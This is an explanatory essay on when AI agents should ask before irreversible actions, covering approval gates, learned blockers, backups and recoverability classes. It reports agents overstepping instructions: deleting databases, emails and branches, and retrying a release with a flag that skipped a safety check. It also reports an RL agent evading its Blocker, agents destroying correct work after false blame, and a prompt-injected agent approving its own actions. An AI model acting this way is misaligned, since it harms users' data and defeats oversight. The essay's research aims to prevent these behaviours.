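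*Aletheia* (2026) tests whether the permissions requested in a coding agent's rules are necessary to complete a given task. Its tasks are specified in advance, so this is easier to judge than it would be for a new request.

Anthropic has responded to broad rules by relying less on the user's list. Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, ignores allow rules broad enough to permit almost any code but still applies narrow ones. A second model reviews actions that the remaining rules don't settle. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this model has more than twenty rules for what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, and a short list of exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists as required. If an action matches a blocking rule and no exception, the model checks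 whether the user authorized it.

The examples in Anthropic's post largely concern how many things an agent acts on and who owns them. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated lines of work in a code project. The agent found the branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and ran a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. The reviewing model is supposed to block both actions because neither user clearly asked for what the agent did.

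Anthropic tested the reviewing model on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The model let through 17% of them, or about nine, though the sample is small. It also wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user's permission covered it. In one case, the user had asked an agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, but hadn't mentioned force-pushing, which overwrites the project's history.

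## The case for asking a person before each irreversible step

An agent that doesn't know whether "clean up the PR" includes overwriting the project's history could ask the person who set the task. That person knows things that no penalty or whitelist contains, such as whether anyone still uses an old folder, or who owns the fence beside a house due for demolition. Nobody has to write these things down in advance, because the agent asks about each case when it comes up.

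Asking also avoids the main fault of a ban on irreversible actions, because the agent can still finish the task once the person agrees. The pause is usually brief. The coding agent that deleted the PocketOS database took nine seconds. The founder could have read "Delete this storage volume?" in less time, and would surely have said no.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an act is unwanted and L the loss if the agent carries out an unwanted act. Let q be the chance that the person catches the error when asked, and c the cost of the interruption, including any delay to the work. An agent that acts without asking has an expected loss of p·L. If it asks, the person catches a share q of the unwanted acts, so the expected loss falls to p·(1 − q)·L, but the interruption costs c. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

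p·q·L > c

Here p is the chance that the act is unwanted, not the chance that it is irreversible. Someone who orders a three-egg omelette wants three eggs broken, so p is close to zero and the agent needn't ask before breaking them. It should ask about a fourth egg if it has reason to think the recipe needs one. The rule therefore supports asking before irreversible steps the person may not want, rather than before every irreversible step.

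The rule assumes the person never refuses a step the task needs. If they refuse a wanted step with probability f, and each such refusal leaves work worth V unfinished, the right-hand side becomes c + (1 − p)·f·V. The value of c is also not always small, since a surgical robot may have to wait for an answer in the middle of an operation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office agent takes 100 steps a day that change something. One step permanently deletes a folder. There is a 5% chance the user wants to keep it, and it would cost $2,000 to rebuild. Each of the other 99 steps has a 1% chance of being unwanted and would cost $20 to fix. Answering a prompt takes ten cents' worth of the user's time, and an attentive user catches 90% of errors.

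Asking about the deletion saves 0.05 × 0.9 × $2,000, or $90. Asking about one of the minor steps saves 0.01 × 0.9 × $20, or 18 cents. Both amounts are more than a prompt costs, so asking is worthwhile for each of the 100 steps considered alone. But a user who sees 100 prompts a day may not read them as carefully as a user who sees one.

| What the agent asks about | q | Loss prevented | Cost of prompts | Net saving |
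|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deletion only | 0.9 | $90.00 | $0.10 | $89.90 |
| All 100 steps | 0.9 | $107.82 | $10.00 | $97.82 |
| All 100 steps | 0.5 | $59.90 | $10.00 | $49.90 |
| All 100 steps | 0.3 | $35.94 | $10.00 | $25.94 |

Asking about everything is better than asking only about the deletion when q is above about 0.83. Below that, the minor prompts do more harm than good, mostly because they make the user more likely to approve the deletion without checking it. An evaluation of a prompt should therefore include the attention it takes away from other prompts.

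### People who block a learning agent

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person check each move a learning agent proposed in three Atari video games before it was played. If the move looked catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. Saunders and Sastry did the checking themselves for the first four and a half hours of training, with the games slowed down. They then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate their decisions, and it took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

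Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose some outcomes to treat that way. In Pong, the paddle had to stay away from the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent had to avoid shooting its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it had to avoid losing a life on the first level. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker overseeing them, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

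Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that could cause catastrophes but received large penalties for doing so. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes entirely. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could win. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability that it would choose the forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. The researchers attribute this to forgetting. Once an agent has learned to avoid a mistake, it stops seeing examples of it, and further training then weakens what it learned. This is a good reason to leave a block in place after the agent seems to have learned.

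The Blocker was less reliable when the agent could gain by getting past it. In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy first level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, because the Blocker didn't detect the danger there. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

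The method's main cost is human time, which the paper estimates as

C = t · ρ · N

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person has to watch for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to a little over four hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. If it had been that high from the start, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days to collect. Supervision therefore becomes more expensive per error caught as the agent improves, and the person spends nearly all of that time watching safe moves.

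None of these games required the agent to cause a catastrophe. The researchers defined a catastrophe as an action the overseer would reject under any circumstances, which excludes necessary damage. Space Invaders comes closest to requiring damage, because a player can shoot a slit through the barriers and fire from behind it. The agent apparently hadn't been using this tactic, and blocking it did no harm. The experiments are good evidence that a person can stop unwanted actions, but the person never had to tell necessary damage from needless damage.

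### Agents that call for help

Xie and colleagues removed the need for constant watching by having the agent call a person when it judged that it was stuck. The person resets the scene and says which of the agent's recent states were still recoverable. If the agent could still recover at one step, it could also have recovered at any earlier step, so each answer halves the steps left to check. An attempt of 100,000 steps takes about 17 answers. The agent uses the answers to train a classifier, and it calls for help when its estimate of reversibility falls below 0.5.

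In simulation, the agent made 80 requests while learning to place a mug on a table and 124 while learning to insert a peg, or roughly one request for every 25,000 steps. Requests became rarer as training went on. The method from *Leave no Trace* needed significantly more. A method that could not ask used only ten resets but made no meaningful progress. A simulated cheetah that could flip onto its back was harder to train and needed about 750 resets to reach its final performance.

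This agent asks for help after something has gone wrong, so it would call the cook's owner after the vase broke. It also treats every state after the first irreversible step as irreversible. If the classifier worked as intended, the estimate would drop when the first egg broke and stay low, and the agent would keep calling for help whether or not the vase was in danger. An all-or-nothing penalty saturates in the same way.

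*Leave no Trace* and Xie and colleagues' method reduce how much a person has to watch the agent but still depend on a person to rescue it. *UniIntervene++* (2026) goes further by having a second learned agent decide when to intervene, what correction to make and when to hand back control, though a person can still take over if needed.

A robot can also ask before it acts. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire. A language model lists four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a confidence to each.

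These confidences may be too high or too low, so the researchers calibrate them on 400 example situations with known right answers. They choose a cut-off so that the right answer scores above it in the required share of cases. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option above the cut-off. It acts if only one remains, and otherwise asks the person to choose.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.2 (the numbers here are invented). If the model gives the plastic bowl a confidence of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both options remain and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.08, only the plastic bowl remains, and the robot picks it up without asking. For tasks with several steps, the researchers calibrate on the lowest confidence in each sequence so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

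If the designer asks for 85% success, the method guarantees that the robot will complete at least 85% of new tasks, provided they resemble the calibration examples. The guarantee has a 1% chance of failing, because the calibration examples might be unrepresentative. Ren and colleagues report that their method met the success rates users specified while needing 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

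The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly (q = 1). Whether the robot asks depends only on its uncertainty, regardless of how much harm a mistake could do. It would ask which of two identical cups to fill, yet it could carry out a destructive step without asking if the model's confidence was high enough. A designer could lower the cut-off for irreversible steps, so that more options remain and the robot asks more often, but someone would first have to decide which steps are irreversible.

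### Magentic-UI's action guard

In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe one way to decide when to ask a person. Magentic-UI is a research prototype from Microsoft in which software agents browse the web, write code and handle files on a user's behalf. Its developers label each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible. The system asks the user to approve actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and goes ahead with those that never are, such as scrolling a page. If an action may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model reviews each proposed action and decides whether the user needs to approve it.

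The language model can allow a click on "Next" and hold a click on "Delete" for approval, which Claude Code's permission rules for browser tools cannot do. The fixed labels reduce the number of decisions that depend on the model's judgement, but an action labelled "always" triggers a prompt even when the user has just asked for it.

Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the system for an hour each. The participants ran three tasks at the same time. They wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Six thought the system shouldn't have asked before adding an item to a shopping cart, which is easy to undo. Three found it excessive to be asked to approve a change of plan they had just requested. But two wanted more prompts than were critically necessary, to be sure of not missing a decision.

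Four participants wanted a third choice besides approving or rejecting an action. This would be particularly useful for necessary irreversible steps, because the right answer is often to go ahead with a modified version of the action. A user might want the agent to delete a folder but keep one file, and a yes-or-no prompt doesn't let them say that.

The study also suggests why q may be low even when people are paying some attention. One participant noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website, which "kinda defeats the point", but trusted the result anyway. Participants running several tasks sometimes found it hard to work out what an agent had done when they came back to it. The study had only twelve participants, who used a new system for an hour, so it can't show how often these problems would occur in daily use.

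In a separate test, a language model simulated the user and answered Magentic-UI's questions on 162 research tasks. When the simulated user had a human-written plan for each task, the success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. The questions don't account for the whole gain, since the simulated user also commented on the agent's plans and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. But the result suggests that a person with the right knowledge can help a great deal without answering many questions.

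### Agents falsely accused of mistakes

A person who is asked may also be wrong. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when somebody blames them for a problem they didn't cause. They built 365 tasks in which the agent's work is already correct when the accusation arrives. The files contain evidence that the work is correct, but the facts that would settle the matter are on a system the agent can't reach. The agent should leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

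In one task, an infrastructure leader blames a website's security certificate for a fault. The certificate is the approved one and has no replacement, so removing it would take the site's secure connection offline. Three models kept the certificate and asked the provider to check, but GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged the same facts and deleted it.

The researchers measured damage by running a fixed set of later events, such as 60 attempts to connect to the website, and counting the failures. Across the 14 models they tested in Claude Code, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7. The stronger models often damaged the work after finding the evidence that supported it, so an agent that understands the situation may still need a safeguard.

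Mao and colleagues then added a gate on irreversible actions. When the agent tries to delete, roll back or reverse verified work, the gate blocks the command until the agent cites new, checkable evidence or a user confirms the action a second time. Across two models, each tested in four agent programs, the gate cut the share of runs with damage from 41.89% to 11.91%. A variant that switched on only when the recent conversation showed signs of a false confession or ignored evidence lowered it slightly further, to 10.82%.

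With the gate, agents still damaged correct work in nearly one run in eight. The gate also did less to change what agents believed, or at least what they told the user, than to prevent damage. Agents accepted the false blame in 39.4% of runs without the gate and 23.1% with it. This matters for approval because a user who reads that the agent's earlier work was faulty will probably agree to let the agent undo it. A second confirmation is weak protection if it comes from the person who made the mistaken accusation.

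The experiment is strong evidence that a gate reduces needless damage, but it doesn't show how often the gate would delay a necessary repair. Every accusation in the tests was false, so an agent that never changed anything would have had a perfect record. Mao and colleagues note that the design could be extended to justified accusations, which would make it possible to measure those delays.

### How many approvals people will read

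An agent that asked only before irreversible actions might not need to ask very often. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise agents built on its models. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, 0.8% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent would ask eight times per thousand actions instead of a thousand.

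The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of a study, explains that Claude Code's default settings at the time required users to approve each action. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approved 93% of these approval prompts.

The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users weren't reading the prompts. The rate would be the same if 7% of the proposed actions were unwanted and users caught all of them. If every refusal stopped an unwanted action, then p·q, the share of proposed actions that were both unwanted and caught, was 0.07. An average prompt was then worthwhile whenever the possible loss was more than about 14 times the harm from the interruption. Finding q, the share of unwanted actions that users caught, would require knowing how many of the approved actions were unwanted.

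Users' behavior as they gain experience is better evidence that the prompts are a burden. Resilient Cyber reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, while people with about 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Anthropic describes this as a steady accumulation of trust, and The Greek Courier adds that some users may be changing the settings to suit their preference for independence. Either way, approval prompts don't protect users who turn them off, so prompting less often may prevent more damage.

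Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of its work steps, compared with about 5% for new users, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic's explanation is that new users have little reason to interrupt because they approve each step beforehand, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is a sensible way to supervise work that can be undone, but an interruption may come too late to prevent a deletion.

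People were also less involved in harder work. The Decoder reports that they had some involvement in 87% of actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Claude Code partly made up for this by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did on complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to jc-aiwiki. But those questions cover any kind of uncertainty, so they don't show whether the agent stops before irreversible steps.

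Developers have responded by sorting actions before anyone sees them, much as Magentic-UI does. In Claude Code's auto mode, tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without review. Anthropic gives two examples of actions its reviewing model blocks. In one, an agent tried to post a script on a public website to get help with it. The agent could delete the post later, but people might already have read it. In the other, a command to release new software failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

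### Written instructions and enforced gates

In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to take special care with potentially destructive actions, on the grounds that the moment before such an action is when stopping for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Anthropic also recognizes that waiting can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so it suggests that Claude find a way to ask someone, or make its choices clear and reversible, and carry on with other work in the meantime.

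OpenAI takes a similar position in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Under the spec, a model should consider asking the user questions and telling them what it plans to do, especially before choices that would be hard to reverse. For longer independent work, OpenAI wants the model and the user to agree beforehand on which side effects are acceptable and when the model must pause for approval.

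Both policies fit the rule for asking, since they have the model ask mostly when L is large. But they leave the model to judge p, L and c, and they work only if the model follows them before it takes an irreversible step.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described on social media how an instruction of this kind had failed. Yue had asked an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw to suggest which emails in an inbox to delete or archive, but to do nothing until told to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was much larger, and the conversation grew so long that the program condensed it to save space. The condensed version left out the instruction to wait, and the agent started deleting emails. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

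This could happen without any bad judgement by the agent, because the instruction was no longer in its context. An enforced gate, with the email program refusing every deletion until Yue pressed a button, would have worked even after the agent lost the instruction. But nobody would carefully read a separate prompt for each of several hundred emails, so one prompt showing the whole list would have suited the task better.

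One anecdote can't show how often instructions fail, but Mao and colleagues directly compared instructions with a gate. In some runs, they replaced the gate with a written rule telling the agent to present new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. The agent kept all its tools, so nothing enforced the rule. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work.

| Model and agent program | No safeguard | Written rule | Gate |
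|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Code | 48.2% | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, OpenCode | 49.7% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, Codex | 49.9% | 31.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, Hermes | 47.9% | 13.3% | 16.6% |
| MiniMax-M3, Claude Code | 41.7% | 5.1% | 11.7% |
| MiniMax-M3, OpenCode | 32.7% | 6.8% | 15.0% |
| MiniMax-M3, Codex | 35.0% | 11.7% | 6.8% |
| MiniMax-M3, Hermes | 30.0% | 8.3% | 5.1% |

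Over all these runs, the written rule did almost as well as the gate, with damage in 13.15% of runs compared with 11.91%. It did better than the gate in three of the eight combinations and was also better at stopping agents from accepting false blame, so written instructions are well worth having. But their effect was less predictable, and for a step that can't be undone, the worst case probably matters more than the average. With GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex, damage occurred in nearly a third of runs under the rule, whereas the gate's highest damage rate in any combination was about a sixth.

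The two approaches also work together. A written rule can make the agent propose fewer harmful actions, so the person has fewer prompts to read, and the gate can catch some of the harmful actions the agent still proposes.

However, the agent must not be able to control the approval step itself. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI in 24 situations designed to trick it, such as web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. With its normal protections, which include the action guard and isolated software containers, none of the attacks worked. The researchers then switched off the protections in an experimental version and varied the hidden instructions until the agent logged into its own control page and approved its own actions.

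## The case for making the step recoverable first

An approval gate doesn't bring files back if a user approves the wrong deletion. Supporters of the fifth view would therefore make the step recoverable before the agent takes it. They argue that many actions are irreversible only because nobody saved the earlier state, and that an agent can often save it just before acting.

An action is irreversible if no sequence of later actions leads back to the earlier state, so an agent can sometimes make an action reversible by preparing for it. Deleting the only copy of a folder has a reversibility of 0. If the agent first copies the folder to another disk, the reversibility of the same deletion rises to the probability that restoring the copy will work. A constraint that would have blocked the deletion may now allow it, so the agent can finish the task without a special exemption.

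### Snapshots, delays, staging and refunds

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes snapshots for agents. It runs the agent's commands in a sandbox and saves the sandbox's files and running programs at chosen points between steps. Each snapshot stores only what has changed, so the system added just 1% to 3% to the time agents took on system and database administration tasks.

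Delayed deletion keeps data for a while after an agent deletes it, but only if the delay covers the route the agent uses. Railway, which hosted the PocketOS database, now holds every deletion for 48 hours. Its web dashboard already had this delay, but the agent in that case had sent its command through a programming interface that deleted data immediately.

With staged changes, nothing leaves the system until a check is complete. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Cordon, which holds an agent's outgoing actions in an outbox and checks them together before releasing them. An email written by mistake could be deleted while it is still in the outbox, but not after release. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a similar buffer reduced irreversible mistakes.

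A compensating action, such as a refund, makes up for a change after it has taken effect. Planarian uses compensating actions for outside services that don't offer snapshots. For example, before an agent changes a remote database, Planarian records the original values so it can write them back. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that this approach works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds.

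Restoring only part of the state can cause new problems. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that corrects a remote database and saves a report of its corrections on the user's computer. Restoring the computer removes the report but leaves the database changed. Restoring may also erase the agent's record of what it has done. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that crashes after making a bank transfer. The software restores it to a point before the transfer, so it pays again. The second payment has a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a separate transfer.

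Few agents have these protections. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rolling back changes was the rarest capability it examined, and that even fewer agents could undo outside effects such as payments.

### Five classes of recoverability

Waghmare and Sufi propose labelling each action by how far someone could undo it. The examples below come from their draft labels.

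| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Viewing changes to code | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state | Saving a version of code | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask each time |
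| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Sending content to outsiders | Never act without explicit permission |

An R1 action has to meet all three of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration. An audit log with a full record of the earlier state is not enough, for example, if nobody has the authority to write that state back or if outsiders can see the change.

Saving the earlier state can move an action into R1, but only if the system confirms that the copy succeeded before the agent acts. A copy never lowers the class of an action that discloses information, because people who saw the information still know it after the file is restored.

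Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 software tools, of which 203 could change something. They put 115 of those in R4 and 31 in R1. Sufi later reviewed all 31, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had suggested, and moved 30 to stricter classes. This suggests that people can easily overestimate what they can restore, although the review was not an independent check.

### Why saving files removed only one request

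Waghmare and Sufi then applied their rules to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. The recordings included 1,209 harmless runs, in which nobody had planted malicious instructions for the agent. The guard they tested requests approval for actions in R2 and above, and before an agent that has read data sends anything to a destination the user hasn't approved.

The guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times in the harmless runs, or about 1.6 times per run. A simpler rule that required approval before any change would have asked 1,895 times. When Waghmare and Sufi assumed that the system saved the earlier state wherever their conditions allowed, the guard's total fell by one, to 1,903.

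Few requests qualified because the test allowed only one kind of saving, copying a private file before the agent added text to it. Agents added text to files only 59 times in the 2,158 recorded runs, including those with planted instructions. Fifteen of these additions met the conditions for saving, and only one of them was in a harmless run.

The kind of work also mattered, because airline, retail and telecom customer service accounted for 1,819 of the 1,904 requests. Agents in those jobs mostly change bookings, orders and accounts, and a copy of a file can't restore a cancelled seat that another passenger has taken.

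The result is therefore weak evidence against backups in general. An agent that mainly edits documents would probably take many more actions that qualify, and the replay didn't test whether the companies could have restored their customer databases. The replay does show that saving files would hardly reduce the number of prompts in customer service, where users may stop reading them carefully.

### Restoring a file can erase a colleague's work

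A saved copy can also cause damage. In another experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, which a simulated colleague sometimes edited afterward, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. Each method gave the same result on all four versions of the file.

| Later edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if the file is unchanged since the agent's edit | Merge the versions |
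|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| To another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | No change | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| To the same line | Colleague's work lost | No change | No change |

Merging compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to separate the two sets of changes. When both sets affected the same line, the merge left the file unchanged, so someone would have to resolve the conflict by hand.

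The same problem arose in Git, a program that records successive versions of code. Undoing the agent's latest saved version normally worked, but if a colleague had since saved another version, the command to undo the last one removed the colleague's version from the current history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on the disk. Checking that the last version was the agent's prevented this mistake. Undoing a version saved during an unfinished merge also lost Git's record that the merge was in progress.

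The agent created a table in a database, and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but also destroyed the colleague's row. A test that only compared the database with its starting state would have counted this as a perfect recovery. A reversibility penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline would also miss the loss.

More selective recovery worked better. When the agent changed a value in the database, the researchers saved the old value and wrote it back only if nobody had changed that row since. This undid the agent's change without disturbing later edits to other rows.

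Waghmare and Sufi also tested closing a browser tab with unsaved text in it. Reopening the tab recovered text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three browsers recovered text from a rich-text editor, but a page that saved every keystroke on the user's computer preserved the text in all three. So a designer can't tell from the name "close tab" alone whether the action is reversible.

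These experiments show that particular recovery methods can fail, but not how often they would fail in practice. Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to test specific claims, and the simulated colleague never made edits during the recovery. They acknowledge that their classifier doesn't make backups and that they haven't shown the classifier reduces harm in real use. The replay also can't show what an agent or user would have done after a prompt.

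### POLAR's search for an inverse

POLAR looks for a way to undo an action before allowing it. A person first assigns each tool to one of five categories. In the first three, another tool can reverse the effects exactly, the effects can be reversed under certain conditions, or another tool can compensate for them at a cost. The other two are for tools that use something up permanently and tools that affect the outside world, and both score 0.

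When the agent proposes a change, POLAR searches these descriptions for a sequence of actions that would undo it. The sequence scores as low as its weakest step:

score = min φ(u)

where φ(u) is the score of each step u. For a compensating step, φ is w × (1 − loss), where w is the author's confidence in the description and loss is the cost of compensation on a scale from 0 to 1. POLAR blocks the change if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below a rejection threshold of 0.80.

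Suppose, with invented numbers, that cancelling a booking loses 5% of its value and the author's confidence is 0.95. The score is about 0.90, so the agent may make the booking. If cancelling loses 25%, the score is about 0.71 and POLAR blocks it. If the agent also proposes to email a certificate, the whole plan scores 0, because nobody can recall the email.

*POLAR* reports tests of six language models on simulated customer-service tasks, with 150 attempts for each combination of model, task type and method. The table shows how much the average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the same model's average without a safeguard.

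| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Nemotron 9B | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

The reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations. The four weaker models did better on airline tasks, perhaps because they made more mistakes for POLAR to block. The two strongest models did worse on both airline and retail tasks, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use POLAR with today's much more capable models.

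The retail results are the most relevant to necessary irreversible actions. POLAR blocked 150 attempts by GPT-OSS 120B to process returns of delivered goods and 103 attempts to exchange them. By blocking these actions because it finds no way to undo them, POLAR acts as a reversibility constraint and can prevent the agent from doing what the customer asked.

The evidence on safety is weaker. Nobody checked how many of the 1,745 blocked decisions would have caused harm, and POLAR never carried out its proposed inverse sequences to see whether they worked. The tests also don't show that searching for an inverse is better than refusing nearly every change. A variant of POLAR that accepted only exact inverses blocked almost everything, because no airline tool had one. It raised Qwen3 8B's airline reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests.

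POLAR can also ask the user for consent instead of refusing, which would suit returns better. But the paper doesn't report how well that version worked, because the surviving records were too inconsistent.

### A television season without a backup

The deleted season of *The Challenge* shows what can happen when people rely on a backup that doesn't work. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had deleted it. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports that hundreds of days of work were lost. The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a technical breakdown and said it knew nothing of AI involvement.

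Five days later, Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4's investigation had ruled out any AI involvement. Editing the season again pushed its launch into 2027.

Given TV4's findings, the case is poor evidence about AI agents but better evidence about backups, since the edit was just as hard to recover whoever deleted it. The deletion belonged in Waghmare and Sufi's R3 because recovery took a great deal of human work, but a working backup might have made it a brief inconvenience.

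The chance that a backup fails also affects whether an agent should ask before acting. Let b be the probability that the backup works. If restoring the data costs nothing, the earlier rule for asking becomes

p·q·(1 − b)·L > c

In the invented office example, asking about the $2,000 folder cost ten cents and prevented an average loss of $90. With a backup that works 99% of the time, asking still prevents an average loss of 90 cents, so it remains worthwhile. Skipping the question makes sense only if the backup works more than about 99.9% of the time. Few people could justify that figure without testing a restore, so an agent should at least check that it can read the copy before deleting the original.

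### Steps that leave nothing to restore

No snapshot can restore a cooked egg or a board sawn in two. A cook can buy another egg, which compensates for the first without restoring it. A surgeon who cuts the wrong duct may be able to repair it, but the patient has still been injured.

Messages have a similar limit. An agent can hold an email in an outbox for an hour, which gives it time to notice a mistake. But the task isn't complete until the email goes out, and after that the recipient may read it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore keep such messages in R4 even if the sender can later delete them.

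Some tasks require an irreversible step. If a customer asks a company to erase their personal data, an agent that quietly keeps a copy hasn't done what the customer asked. Keeping the data for 48 hours would guard against an accidental request, but the agent must eventually destroy the last copy.

A designer can therefore make many file edits and deletions recoverable, often with little effort. Cooking, cutting and sending a message can't be made recoverable, so the designer still needs one of the other four views to decide when an agent may take those steps.

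## Can a machine tell necessary damage from needless damage?

An agent that makes omelettes needs some way to tell which irreversible steps are part of the job. Supporters of weighing hope to do this by measuring the damage, mostly without asking what people value, while those who favour a whitelist or an approval gate leave the judgement to a person.

### A bucket of water beside a pool

In *Reversible changes*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues that a machine can't tell necessary damage from needless damage by measurement alone. In his thought experiment, a robot can reach its destination by wading through a shallow pool. In front of the pool is a bucket of water with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water. The robot's fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool.

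Whether the robot can undo the kick depends on what people care about. If any water will do, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If somebody balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring the balance will take a lot of difficult work. If the bucket holds the water from the last bath a woman's husband took before he died, the robot can't restore it.

Armstrong argues that the robot can't play safe by walking round every bucket. Nearly every action permanently changes something that somebody could conceivably care about, so a robot that avoided all such changes would never move. It has to be able to kick the bucket when nobody minds and there is something to gain. According to Armstrong, only human preferences separate these cases from the ones where it must not kick the bucket.

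A better damage measure doesn't help here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that kicking the bucket saves the robot 5 points and that a measure based only on the physical state scores the spilled water as 0.1. The penalty is 0.1β for both the tap water and the widow's bath water, so the robot kicks both buckets if β is below 50 and neither if it is above 50. Relative reachability could distinguish breaking the eggs from breaking the eggs and the vase because breaking both destroyed more. The two spills are the same size and differ only in how much they matter to somebody.

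### Replies to the bucket argument

Several people working on these measures replied to Armstrong's post. Turner, whose attainable utility preservation was one of the methods it criticized, objected that the method is meant to stop an agent from taking away people's power to get what they want from the agent, and doesn't try to work out what a small impact means to people. Kicking the bucket would disturb most of the auxiliary goals, so the agent would walk around it, and Turner saw no real risk in that.

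This is a fair defence of the method as a guard against catastrophe. It doesn't help with the omelette, though, because an agent that avoids breaking eggs can't make one. Armstrong made much the same point in reply, arguing that an agent that is never willing to do the equivalent of kicking the bucket isn't willing to act at all.

Michael Cohen, another commenter, thought that attainable utility preservation might separate some of the cases without any information about preferences. An agent that spilled an expensive salt mixture would have to spend resources remaking it before pursuing any goal that used it, so the penalty would be higher for spilling the industrial bucket than for spilling tap water. Cohen was very unsure that the method would work this way. Even if it does, it covers only damage that makes many different goals harder to achieve. The bath water has no such use, so the robot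 would treat it like tap water.

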